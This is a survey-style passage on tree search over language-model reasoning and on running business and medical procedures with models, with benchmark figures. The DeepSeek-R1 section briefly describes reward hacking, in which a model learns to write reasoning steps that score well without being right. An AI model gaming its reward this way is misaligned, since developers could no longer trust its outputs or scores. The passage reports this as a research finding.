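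The evaluator in the last row also gave a score of 0 to any program that failed to run. This check mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues looked at 50 of CodeLlama-13B's mistakes on Bird, and in half of them the model had preferred a query that could not run.

Tree search did no better than re-ranking on Spider, even though the evaluator, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was 90% accurate. Tree search solved 66% of the problems and re-ranking solved 67%. One likely reason is that the 90% was measured on a fixed set of programs, whereas a search keeps producing new ones and can be misdirected by a single wrong program with a high score. On Bird, with the same evaluator, re-ranking took 18 seconds per question and tree search took 263.

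These models are now old. GPT-4-Turbo had already passed 90% on GSM8K, but the researchers left it out of the full search because of its cost. The link they found between evaluator accuracy and search performance will likely remain useful after the scores are out of date.

### Scoring single steps

A process reward model is an evaluator that developers train to score individual reasoning steps. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) propose that the score should be the probability that a partial solution can be completed correctly through valid steps. If the scores always ranked the next steps correctly and the controller had access to every possible step, a search of width 1 would be enough.

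They tested a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, together with its own process reward model on 23 sets of problems.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 chains | 71.4% |
| Best of 8 chains, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 chains correct | 79.8% |

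Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring state, wherever it is in the tree. None of the searches beat the best of 8 chains, although they generated considerably more tokens. The last row shows that the model often produced a correct answer that the evaluator did not pick.

The scores were least reliable early in a solution, when a search makes its most important choices. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the answer was about 0.37 ten steps before the end of a chain and about 0.5 near the end. Picking the best of 8 complete chains uses only the last score, which is the most reliable. The Monte Carlo tree search in this test also used only the scores of finished answers, and Cinquin and colleagues think this is why it had the best average rank among the searches. Giving the width-1 search 20 candidates per step instead of 6 did not improve its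 accuracy.

The scores were also more reliable on GSM8K and MATH, which the reward model was trained on, than on the other sets. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) tries to correct for this kind of weakness. Its method estimates how uncertain the reward model is about each step and trains a controller to allocate the search budget. The paper reports that this method was more accurate than other search methods at several budgets.

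### Searching too much and too little

In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that a best-first search on GSM8K spent about as many tokens on easy problems as on hard ones. They identified two causes and designed a method, FETCH, to correct them.

Over-exploration happens when the tree contains the same idea several times. For example, one branch contains "3 + 4 = 7", another contains "4 + 3 = 7", and the search explores both. FETCH uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. It groups new states with similar lists and treats each group as one state. The researchers had to retrain the embedding model because it was often insensitive to the numbers in a text, which is a serious flaw in mathematics.

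Under-exploration happens when the scores are noisy. The search jumps from one path to another as the scores fluctuate and leaves many paths unfinished. Wang and colleagues found that different correct solutions to the same problem could get very different scores, especially if the problem was hard. They attribute this to how developers train such evaluators. The target score for a state is usually the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer, and the sample is small. With 8 samples and a true chance of 50% of reaching the right answer, the share is exactly 25% or 75% about one time in five.

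FETCH therefore trains the evaluator on a smoother target, which for the state after step i is

G_i^λ = (1 − λ) Σ_t λ^(t−1) v(s_(i+t)) + λ^(T−i−1) G_i

Here G_i is the noisy share, v(s_(i+t)) is the evaluator's score for the state t steps later, T is the number of steps in the solution, and t runs from 1 to T − i − 1. The target is the noisy share when λ = 1, the next state's score when λ = 0, and a mix of the two for values in between. During the search, FETCH also averages the scores of several evaluators.

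Merging similar states can also stop a search from improving. Mahila and Maurya (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested another merging method with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. It reached candidate answers efficiently, but its aggressive merging permanently discarded unexplored paths. The search could then run out of states to extend while it still had tokens left.

More search can make answers worse. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy fell at large token budgets on both GSM8K and the Game of 24, and proposes a different way of allocating tokens that improves results at those budgets. Accuracy may fall because a longer search gives the evaluator more chances to make a mistake. If 1 in 100 wrong answers gets a top score, a search that scores 10 wrong answers has about a 10% chance of giving at least one of them a top score, and a search that scores 100 has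 a 63% chance.

### Why the classical guarantees do not carry over

A better evaluator raises a search's success rate, but classical search algorithms can also offer guarantees. A search algorithm is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists, and optimal if the solution it finds has the lowest cost. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that full breadth-first search finds the solution with the fewest steps. Uniform-cost search, which always extends the path with the lowest cost so far, finds the solution with the lowest total cost.

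The algorithm A* also uses a heuristic. As in the earlier Blocksworld example, it adds the cost so far, g(n), to the estimated remaining cost, h(n), and extends the state with the lowest total:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

The proof that A* finds the cheapest solution requires an admissible heuristic, meaning one that never overestimates.

To see how the proof works, suppose A* is about to return a solution with cost 4 when another has cost 3. Some state on the lower-cost path must still be on the list of states to extend. Because h never overestimates, that state's f is at most 3, so A* would have extended it before accepting the solution with cost 4.

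With a language model, this argument can fail in two places. First, the state may be missing from the list because the model never proposed the step that leads to it. The number of possible thoughts grows exponentially with their length, so the controller receives only a small sample of them. If the model proposes the necessary step in 5% of its samples, five independent samples will miss it 77% of the time.

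The state may also be on the list with too high an estimate. Say it has cost 1 so far and the true remaining cost is 2, but the model estimates 4. Its f is then 5, so A* returns the solution that costs 4.

ToolChain* and Q*, two methods Sharon discusses, run A* on a language model's reasoning. ToolChain* bases its heuristic on stored plans and a model's estimate of the remaining length, while Q* uses a trained model. Neither heuristic is provably admissible, so neither method is guaranteed to find the best path. Beam search has even weaker guarantees because it permanently discards states. Monte Carlo tree search handles random proposals better because it samples repeatedly, but its proofs assume that the estimates stabilize over time, which a language model's scores may not do.

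### Comparing methods at equal cost

A fair test of tree search compares it with other methods that use the same amount of computation, such as sampling more reasoning chains. Researchers do not yet have a common way to run this test. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* calls for a standard way to report computation, and Cai and colleagues list evaluating methods at equal amounts of computation among the field's open problems.

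The FETCH experiments allow a rough comparison because they report the average number of tokens generated per problem. They used a version of LLaMA-3-8B for GSM8K and a version of Mistral-7B for MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Weighted voting is a majority vote in which each chain's vote counts in proportion to its score.

| Method | GSM8K | Tokens | MATH | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
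| One chain | 65.7% | 80 | 30.2% | 250 |
| Self-consistency | 75.3% | 830 | 34.0% | 2,440 |
| Best-scoring chain | 81.9% | 830 | 35.2% | 2,440 |
| Weighted voting | 81.7% | 830 | 37.2% | 2,440 |
| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2,470 | 38.2% | 6,510 |
| Best-first search with merging | 83.6% | 880 | 38.0% | 2,890 |
| Best-first search with all of FETCH | 85.2% | 870 | 38.4% | 3,040 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% | 10,700 | 37.4% | 59,000 |

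On GSM8K, plain best-first search used three times as many tokens as picking the best-scoring chain and gained half a point. With merging, it gained 1.7 points with nearly the same number of tokens. On MATH, it beat weighted voting by only 4 problems out of 500 and used 18% more tokens. The full version of FETCH did better on GSM8K, but it also had improved evaluators, which the sampling methods in the table apparently lacked. The token counts exclude computation by the evaluators and the embedding model.

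So tree search can do slightly better with the same amount of computation. The results of Cinquin and colleagues may seem to conflict with this, possibly because the GSM8K evaluator was trained on GSM8K's own training problems, whereas most of the 23 sets in their study were unfamiliar to the reward model.

Token counts also don't fully measure the time and computation a method needs. Independent chains can run at the same time, while each level of a tree can start only after the level above it finishes. But a tree's branches share their opening text, and Sharon notes that newer software can store and reuse the computation for that text.

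### Reasoning models search inside one chain

A model can also use its computation to write a single, longer chain of reasoning. Reasoning models do this, and *DeepSeek-R1*, a report from the company DeepSeek, describes how one of them learned to do it.

For each training question, an early version called R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. Code checked whether each final answer was correct and in the right format, and gave it a reward r. The training algorithm then computed each answer's advantage over the group:

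A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If 4 of the 16 answers receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. It uses no evaluator to score the intermediate steps and no demonstrations of backtracking.

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew much longer. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. In one example, the model had turned an equation with nested square roots into a fourth-degree polynomial, then stopped and restarted from the original equation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that the model is reconsidering what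 it wrote.

A chain like this contains a search, but the model chooses every branch itself, and no controller enforces a width or a rule for backtracking. The tree exists only in the text the model writes. Abandoned attempts stay in that text, so the model can return to them.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs search trees from the reasoning of models playing a game. Models with larger trees tended to win more often. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, which built larger trees and won more often at the higher of two reasoning-effort levels. The paper presents this as evidence that search causes the improvement, although the extra tokens may have helped in other ways. It also finds that the models' planning is short-sighted.

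DeepSeek-R1 uses more tokens on harder problems, unlike the best-first search that FETCH set out to correct. On a collection of competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711. A majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's answers used more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1 but hardly improved the result. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this is because independent samples cannot build on one another, so the model repeats its mistakes. Because the two models are different, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of a longer chain.

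### Adding external search to a reasoning model

DeepSeek also tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists both among its unsuccessful attempts. The process reward models had three problems. It was hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It was also hard to tell whether a step was correct, because automatic labels could be poor and human labels were too slow to produce at scale. The third problem was reward hacking, where the model learns to write steps that score well without being right.

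In its tree search, DeepSeek had the model tag its reasoning steps and used an evaluator to guide the search over them. It then trained both the model and the evaluator on the answers the search found. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so DeepSeek capped the number of extensions per state, but this could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. A good evaluator was also hard to train, and without one the model stopped improving.

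These failures concern the use of search to train a model. The same report says that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, and that tree search can improve a model's answers if a trained evaluator is already available. It also warns against concluding that the methods cannot work.

External methods can still help a trained reasoning model. A majority vote raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%. The gain is only about two problems out of 30, but it shows that a fresh attempt can avoid errors made in a long chain. At least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90% of the problems. The DeepSeek-R1 report suggests that Monte Carlo tree search could complement long chains in the same way, but it gives figures only for voting.

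There is little direct evidence on tree search over reasoning models. The experiments with CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Math, LLaMA-3 and Mistral used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters that write fairly short solutions. The evaluators in these experiments may not work on reasoning chains of 10,000 tokens, where the model may later correct a step that looks wrong.

Some researchers have instead moved the search back into training. Parascandolo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *BFS-PO*, use it to shorten the chains of reasoning models. Their algorithm takes the shortest correct answer found so far and looks for the token where the model was most uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

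H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 split gives only 0.08. The algorithm goes back to the most uncertain point, samples new continuations from there, and repeats this three times. It needs no process reward model because it only checks finished answers. Parascandolo and colleagues report both shorter chains and higher accuracy.

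### Where an exact checker exists

Tree search works best when code can check whether an answer is right. Chen and colleagues found that, with a simulated evaluator that made no mistakes, tree search solved 76.2% of the Spider problems and re-ranking solved 71.0%. Spider was the only test set where tree search had a statistically significant advantage over re-ranking, and it had no such advantage with any of the real evaluators.

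An exact checker helps plain sampling too. In the test with Qwen2.5-Math, it would have raised the result for 8 chains from 72.7% to 79.8%. Search adds most when correct chains are rare and code can also check the intermediate steps. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model proposes the right one 20% of the time. A complete chain is then correct about once in 3,125 attempts. If code could recognise each right step, the controller would need about five proposals per step, or 25 in total. The Game of 24 resembles this case because early mistakes ruined most chains.

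Few problems offer such a complete check of partial solutions. Code can usually confirm that a move is legal or that a program runs, but a legal move may still not lead to a solution. A checker that recognises only finished answers scores every state 0 at the start, so it can't guide the search there. Chen and colleagues saw this on Bird, even with the perfect evaluator. They examined 25 problems that iterative correction solved and tree search did not, and in 12 of them the search had chosen the wrong partial program from several with equal scores.

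Partial checks are still useful. When the researchers rejected programs that failed to run and showed GPT-3.5-Turbo the results of the others, the average time for tree search on Bird fell from 405 seconds to 263, probably because the search spent less time on dead ends.

For some problems, code can do the entire search. Sharon describes LLM+P, a 2023 method in which the language model only translates the problem into a formal planning language, and a classical planner then solves it. The planner can list every legal move and compute an admissible heuristic, so the guarantees of classical search apply again, but only to the problem as the model translated it. If the translation leaves out a rule, the planner may return a plan that breaks it.

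## How is a hand-built procedure turned into something a model can run?

Unlike in tree search, where the model proposes the steps, people have already chosen the steps of a hand-built procedure, often years before anyone thought of using a language model. The shop's returns policy might be a page in a staff handbook, a poster with boxes and arrows, or something experienced staff teach new staff. To run it with a model, someone has to write it in a form that a program can store, then decide how much of the work of following it to leave to the model.

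### Indented text

Plain text is the form that takes the least work. *Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) describes an agent for sellers on the online marketplace Flipkart. One of its procedures, for sellers who want to know why the site has blocked a listing, is a block of text with indents marking the branches: check the seller's status; if it is active, ask for the listing number; check the listing; if it is blocked, check the reason, and so on.

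The agent repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads the whole procedure and a record of what has happened so far, and writes the name of the next action.
2. An embedding model finds the closest match in a table of permitted actions, so the wording doesn't have to be exact.
3. A second language model prepares the action, for example by writing a question to the seller or filling in the details of a database query. A third interprets the seller's replies.
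4. The program carries out the action and adds an entry to the record (the execution memory). Each entry holds the action, what came back, and whether the action succeeded.

The first model chooses every branch, so the structure is advisory, even though a program keeps the record. This also lets the agent handle some cases that the written procedure doesn't cover. The model retried a failed database query, and when a seller gave an invalid listing number, it went back and asked for the number. To prevent endless loops, the program ends the conversation if an action repeats more than twice.

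Kulkarni tested the agent on 220 simulated conversations with 1,221 steps. GPT-4o-mini chose the right next step 97.8% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 only 56.5%. Both models are now out of date, but the gap shows how much this form depends on the model that reads it. Conversations averaged five or six steps, so even at 97.8% about one in nine would contain at least one wrong step, or fewer if the errors cluster in the same conversations.

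### A graph that limits the next action

A program can do more if it stores the procedure as a graph. *SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a decision graph in which each node is an action and each connection has a condition, either IF something is true or ALWAYS. A connection can lead back to an earlier node, which a tree does not allow. The shop would need such a loop to ask for a photo of the battery and then return to node B.

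At each node, the program shows the model only the conditions and functions that come next, and the model chooses which function to call. After node C of the returns procedure, for example, the model could send the case to review or issue a refund, but it could not grant store credit. The program infers the branch from the function the model calls. If two branches lead to the same function, the program first offers a placeholder function for each branch, and the model picks one.

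Ye and colleagues tested this on 50 customer-service procedures from five industries, running each one 100 times. Their agent, which used GPT-4, followed exactly the right path in 99.8% of runs. An ordinary agent given the same procedures as bulleted text did so in 67.4%. However, the researchers had rewritten each procedure until their agent completed a series of test runs without errors, which they warn biases the comparison.

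In six of the nine failed runs examined, the model chose the wrong branch, and in the other three it called a function that did not exist. Even when given a short list of options, a model can write something that isn't on it, so the program has to reject any output that doesn't match one of the options.

The wording of the conditions also mattered. In a procedure for internet faults, one condition read "an interruption has been detected". An earlier step had checked for outages in the customer's area and returned a similar-sounding result, which the model may have confused with the state of the customer's own line. Ye and colleagues changed the condition to name the exact field and value to look for, and made a similar change elsewhere. The agent then followed the right path in 98 of 100 runs, up from 84.

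These branches arguably did not need a model. Every function in the benchmark returned a category, a yes-or-no value or a number, and the paper's sample procedures store each condition in a form that code could check directly.

### A state machine

Engineers have long described processes such as the control of traffic lights as finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. (A state here is a stage of the process, whereas in tree search it is a partial solution.) Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, apply this idea to language models. The next state depends on the current state s and the history h of everything written so far:

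s′ = δ(s, h)

The function δ can be a simple rule, such as "if the last message contains the word 'Error', go to the error state". It can also be a call to a language model, which is useful when the history is too varied for such a rule. Each state has its own short instruction for the model, and the program may also run tools in that state.

The main example is answering questions from a database. In the first state, the program always lists the tables, without consulting the model. The model then examines the tables in the Observe state and writes a query in the Solve state. If the query runs, the program moves to Verify, where the model judges whether the result answers the question. If the query fails, the program moves to Error, where the model gets instructions for recovering. Code chooses nearly all of these branches, but the decision to finish depends on the model's judgement.

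With GPT-3.5, this system solved 63.7% of 1,034 database tasks. ReAct, in which a model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action, solved 50.7%. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the examples in the ReAct prompt to follow a similar sequence of steps, its score rose to 57.7%. So about half of the improvement came from showing the model a better procedure, and the rest from running it as a state machine. With GPT-4-Turbo, the rewritten prompt lowered ReAct's score from 60.2% to 57.9%, while the state machine reached 69.3%.

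With GPT-3.5, the state machine also cost about a fifth as much as ReAct, mainly because each call used a short instruction for the current state instead of a long prompt covering the whole task. These results are from early 2024, and newer models may need less help.

### Converting a medical guideline

People wrote or at least corrected the procedures above for a program to run, but most organisations start from documents written for people. In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a language model convert three medical guidelines into trees. The headache and prostate cancer guidelines were text, and the lower back pain guideline was a flowchart. The model wrote each tree in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and gave every node a name, criteria and an action. It converted long guidelines in pieces, which were then joined into one tree.

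Some nodes check a single feature, such as a sudden, severe "thunderclap" headache, and lead straight to an action if it is present. Others require a minimum number of features, such as at least two of three for a diagnosis of migraine. At these nodes, the program asks the model about each feature separately and compares the number of positive answers with the threshold. It then follows the corresponding branch and logs every question and answer.

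During the conversion, the model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a diagnosis required, put loosely related checks into the same node, or got the name of a feature wrong. It also did not always treat a time condition, such as "symptoms lasting more than six weeks", as a separate criterion. Deng and colleagues checked each tree by hand and corrected it, mostly by changing the prompt and generating the tree again.

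This check is essential because a conversion error, such as a mistyped limit at node A, affects every case that reaches that node. The experiments were also unlikely to catch mistakes that the manual check missed, because another language model wrote the test cases from the finished trees.

GPT-4o ran the trees on these invented patients and found every patient who needed a referral. It chose the right pathway less reliably, and in the headache test it referred more than 20 of the 30 patients who needed no referral. Deng and colleagues attribute the unnecessary referrals to caution about subjective symptoms and to phrases such as "denies neurological deficits", which mention a symptom only to rule it out.

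The tree's structure probably made this worse, because urgent conditions come first and a single "yes" ends the run. If a healthy patient goes through 15 such checks and the model wrongly answers "yes" to each 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

The model also made mistakes about time during the runs. The back-pain guideline has separate branches for a first episode within 12 weeks and for pain that has not improved after one to six weeks, and the model sometimes followed the wrong one. It might be safer to have the model extract the date the pain began and have code count the weeks, although a patient's notes may not give a date.

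### Three ways to run the returns procedure

The format of a procedure does not determine what chooses each branch. The shop could store its three questions as text, a tree or a state machine, and each format could be run in any of three ways.

The shop can put all three questions, the order details and the customer's message in the prompt. The model then compares the dates, judges the battery, compares the price with 200 and chooses the outcome. Its position in the procedure is recorded only in the text it writes. The shop stores only the conversation unless it adds something like Agent-S's execution memory, so if the model skips node C, the only sign may be a missing sentence.

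The controller sends the model one node at a time, starting with node A, and waits for an answer. When the model answers "yes", the controller records the answer and sends node B. The model cannot skip ahead to a refund unless it has another way to issue one. But it still compares the dates itself. If it mistakes 28 days for more than 30, the controller will record the wrong answer and refuse the return.

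**Facts from the model, branches in code.** The model reads only the customer's message and reports whether the item is faulty. The program takes the delivery date and price from the order database and runs the rules:

```
if days_since_delivery > 30:  refuse
elif not faulty:              store credit
elif price > 200:             human review
else:                         refund
```

| | Everything in the prompt | One step at a time | Facts from the model, branches in code |
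|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares dates and prices | Model | Model | Code |
| Who judges "faulty" | Model | Model | Model |
| Who picks the next node | Model | Controller, from the model's answer | Code, from stored facts |
| What the shop stores | The conversation | The current node and each answer | The facts, where they came from, and the path |

All three designs are equally exposed to a mistake at node B.

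Real systems often combine these designs. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) puts a second model between the customer-service agent and the procedure. After each customer message, this model reads the conversation, works out which steps are complete, and advises the agent on how to handle the first incomplete step. Code stores the position in the workflow, so it does not depend on either model's memory. The agent can ignore the advice. The program blocks the agent's first unauthorised attempt to change an account, but allows the change if the agent immediately tries again.

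The agent succeeded in all four attempts on 25% of 40 telephone-support tasks with no workflow, 32.5% with the entire workflow in its prompt, and 67.5% with the second model. When the second model had the original policy text instead of the workflow, the success rate was only 35%. Both the graph and the separate tracking therefore seem to have mattered.

### Learning the questions from examples

Sometimes nobody has written the questions down. A shop may have thousands of old complaints and its staff's decisions on them, but no agreed test for a faulty item. Classical decision-tree algorithms can learn a tree from labelled examples, but they need data in columns, such as age or price. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) extends these algorithms to ordinary text. Each node in its Agentic Classification Tree is a yes-or-no question that a language model answers about the text.

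The algorithm needs a way to tell whether a question separates the labels well. It uses Gini impurity, which is the chance that two examples drawn at random from a group, with replacement, have different labels. If p_k is the share of the group with label k,

Gini = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

Suppose six of ten complaints are eligible for a refund. The impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. The question "Does the customer describe something that does not work?" gets "yes" for five complaints, all eligible, and "no" for the other five, one of which is eligible.

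| Group | Eligible | Ineligible | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6 | 4 | 0.48 |
| "Yes" | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "No" | 1 | 4 | 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32 |

Each group contains half of the complaints, so the weighted impurity is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. A question that put three eligible and two ineligible complaints in each group would leave the impurity at 0.48.

To find a good question, the algorithm works as follows:

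1. Start with a question that reveals nothing about the task: does this example belong to the positive class?
2. Have the model answer it for every text, split the texts by answer, and compute the weighted impurity.
3. In each group, show the model up to 50 texts where the answer matched the label and up to 50 where it did not, and ask what distinguishes them.
4. Use this feedback and the impurity to have the model criticise the question and rewrite it.
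5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, such as 20, and keep the question with the lowest impurity.
6. Do the same within the "yes" group and the "no" group. Stop when a group is pure enough or too small, or when the tree reaches its maximum depth. Each final group gets the label that most of its texts have.

In the example, the "yes" group is already pure. The algorithm could look for another question to isolate the one eligible complaint in the "no" group, but a question that fits a single complaint may not work on new ones. Such algorithms therefore limit the depth of the tree. Grari and colleagues mostly used two to four levels and told the model to keep the questions simple.

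The process takes many calls to the model. With 1,000 texts and 20 rounds, finding the first question alone takes 20,000 answers.

The table shows the average accuracy with four fairly small language models. DSPy searches for good worked examples to put in a prompt, and RuleFit learns rules from the words in a text without using a language model. The last column gives the better of two settings for each task, which may slightly overstate the new method's accuracy.

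| Task | Chain of thought | DSPy | RuleFit | Agentic Classification Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis from symptoms | 62.3% | 65.1% | 80.2% | 72.8% |
| Spam emails | 89.4% | 97.2% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| Attempts to get round a model's safety rules | 84.5% | 90.4% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Bank customers who leave | 49.8% | 54.1% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 94.1% | 95.2% | 75.2% | 95.1% |

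The trees usually beat the prompting methods, even though the prompting methods had the advantage of a task description. RuleFit did better than the trees on tuberculosis and on attempts to get around safety rules. It did badly on film reviews, where words can mean different things in different contexts, and its rules are hard to read. For example, one tests whether the word "nasal" has a weight of at most 0.238.

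A doctor could check a tree of plain questions. Grari and colleagues compared the symptoms in their tuberculosis questions with those in medical sources. Both included coughing up blood, fever, weight loss, swollen lymph nodes and fatigue. The learned questions left out four symptoms that the sources listed, including chest pain and loss of appetite, and added severe pain and shortness of breath.

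Readable questions matter because the algorithm learns whatever predicts the labels. If the shop's staff used to give refunds to customers who complained loudly, the best question might be "Is the customer angry?" A manager could see that question and remove it, which would be much harder if the same pattern were encoded in a model's weights.

### Repairing a tree one question at a time

*SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) allows repairs other than removing a bad question. It stores the questions, the model's answers and the tree separately, so that people can correct each without rebuilding the rest. The paper calls the model that answers the questions the "judge".

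Every question has written criteria for answering Yes, No or Unknown. Unknown separates a condition that the text does not settle from one that is false. If a customer writes only "I'd like to return this", a yes-or-no tree may treat the item as not faulty and give her store credit. With an Unknown branch, the shop could ask her what is wrong.

SemTree builds its tree from a pool of such questions. At each node it picks the question with the largest information gain, or drop in entropy. Entropy is the measure of uncertainty that BFS-PO applied to tokens. For the ten complaints above, entropy falls from 0.97 bits to a weighted average of 0.36, a gain of 0.61 bits.

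Gao and colleagues tested the method on the 8,276 test cases of ShARC, a dataset in which each case pairs a written rule with a person's question and circumstances. The system must answer yes, no or irrelevant, or say that it needs more information. The tree got 67.7% right with about three questions per case, and the same judge got 68.2% when asked for the answer directly. The tree produced a path that a person can inspect and correct, but it did not improve accuracy here.

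One of their examples is an advertising rule that forbids claims that a product makes people taller, except claims about children. The judge identified such a claim in a listing for a seaweed calcium supplement. At the next node, it classified the claim as being about children, with a probability of only 0.51, although the listing mentioned none, so the system missed the violation. A reviewer could open that node, change the answer to No and rerun the tree, which then gave the right result.

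There are three main repairs, depending on what went wrong:

- If the question is ambiguous, a person or a language model rewrites it, and the judge answers the new version.
- If the judge answered a clear question wrongly, the reviewer's correction becomes training data for the judge.
- If the answers are right but the tree combines them badly, an editor changes that part of the tree.

In a test of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, the first tree was right 82.0% of the time. Choosing a better threshold for turning the judge's scores into answers raised this to 84.8%. Rewording 14 questions and training the judge on 83 corrected answers brought it to 86.2%.

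Repairing a tree can also introduce new errors. On ShARC, adding a round of new questions based on the tree's mistakes fixed 975 wrong decisions but made 701 correct ones wrong. Anyone who edits a node therefore needs to rerun the old cases.

### What does "faulty" mean?

In the third version of the returns procedure, the code tests "faulty" the same way it tests the price. The two look equally exact in the stored record, but the price comes from a database and "faulty" comes from a model's reading of "barely lasts an hour". Putting a vague word in a node shows where the judgement takes place, but a person or a model still has to make it.

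In SemTree's tests, two judges gave very different answers to one question about the same 5,243 cases. The first answered Yes 199 times and never answered Unknown, while the second answered Yes 2,156 times and Unknown 1,244 times. When the second judge ran a tree built for the first, accuracy on ShARC was 47.9%. A tree rebuilt on the second judge's answers reached 64.4%, though from a different pool of questions. Some of the disagreement may reflect a weaker first judge rather than vague wording. Still, a shop that changes its model may change what counts as "faulty" even if its written policy stays the same.

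One remedy is to replace the vague word with something the program can measure. The shop could call a battery faulty if it lasts less than half as long as advertised. The model would then extract "one hour" from the message, and code would compare it with the ten hours in the manual. This makes the decision easier to check, but someone has to choose the threshold, and the rule doesn't cover other faults, such as a laptop that smells of burning.

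Another remedy is to split the question. When Gao and colleagues had the judge apply the whole advertising rule in one question, it wrongly flagged 24 of 65 listings but missed none of the 18 real violations. When they asked separate questions about the claim and the exception for children, it wrongly flagged only 5 listings but missed 3 violations. Splitting the rule also made the errors easier to find.

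For node B, the shop could write criteria like SemTree's. The answer is Yes if the product fails to do something described in its listing, No if the customer has only changed her mind, and Unknown if the message doesn't make clear which. If the listed battery life is ten hours, our customer's battery is clearly faulty. If it is "up to two hours", the judge has to decide how much "barely" and "up to" allow for, because the criteria don't cover that.

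## Do models follow the procedure they are given?

If the shop puts its three questions in the prompt, a model could answer all three and correctly send the customer's case to human review. It could also skip the questions and choose human review because the customer sounds annoyed. Anyone who checks only the result would count both runs as correct.

Some benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) for procedure-following score the final answer, which only requires comparing it with the correct one. Others score the steps the model took, which requires someone to decide which steps were necessary and in what order.

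### Benchmarks that score the outcome

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,411 tasks built from procedures in 12 business domains, such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and verifying business customers. Experts wrote the procedures, a language model refined them and generated the tools and data, and the experts checked the results. Each tool returns a stored answer, so every agent has access to the same information.

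The tests covered 11 models, eight of them versions of Anthropic's Claude, in two simple agents. One agent calls tools directly, and the other uses ReAct, which alternates between thoughts and actions. An agent succeeds if its final output matches the correct one.

Claude Opus 4 with ReAct had the highest average, 72.4%. It got every patient registration right, but only 31% of the business verifications and 27% of the content-moderation cases. Newer models did not always do better. With ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 68.7%, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, averaged 63.3%. The agent's design stayed the same for every model, so Sonnet 4.5 might have done better in an agent built for it.

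Unnecessary tools also caused errors. The agent had 26 tools for annotating driving videos but needed only 6. When the researchers removed the other 20, Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 20.8% to 37%.

In the first version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), the tool-calling agent averaged 27% and the ReAct agent 48%. In the 2026 version, they averaged 65.9% and 61.1%. Both the tasks and the models changed between versions, so the difference is only a rough sign of progress.

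*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 397 tasks from 23 business scenarios, based on real requests that departments of the Chinese company Meituan had sent to language models. The instructions average about 5,000 tokens. The researchers chose cases that reflected users' difficulties with language models, so its scores probably overstate how often models fail in routine work.

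A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.2, and anything else scores 0. DeepSeek-V3.1, in its reasoning mode, came first among 18 models with a score of 46 out of 100, but it answered only 132 of the 397 tasks (33%) correctly.

The benchmark separates deep procedures, which have long chains of conditions, from wide ones, which have at most three levels but sometimes more than ten options at a single node. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 64 on the deep scenarios and 32 on the wide ones. Since a wrong answer in the right format earns 20 points out of 100, an average of 32 means about 15% of the answers were fully right.

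Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and found that, on deep procedures, models often wrongly concluded that the case already met the conditions for a later step and skipped ahead. Other errors came from the conversations. In one, a customer threatened to complain and later decided to let the matter go, but models still recorded a complaint.

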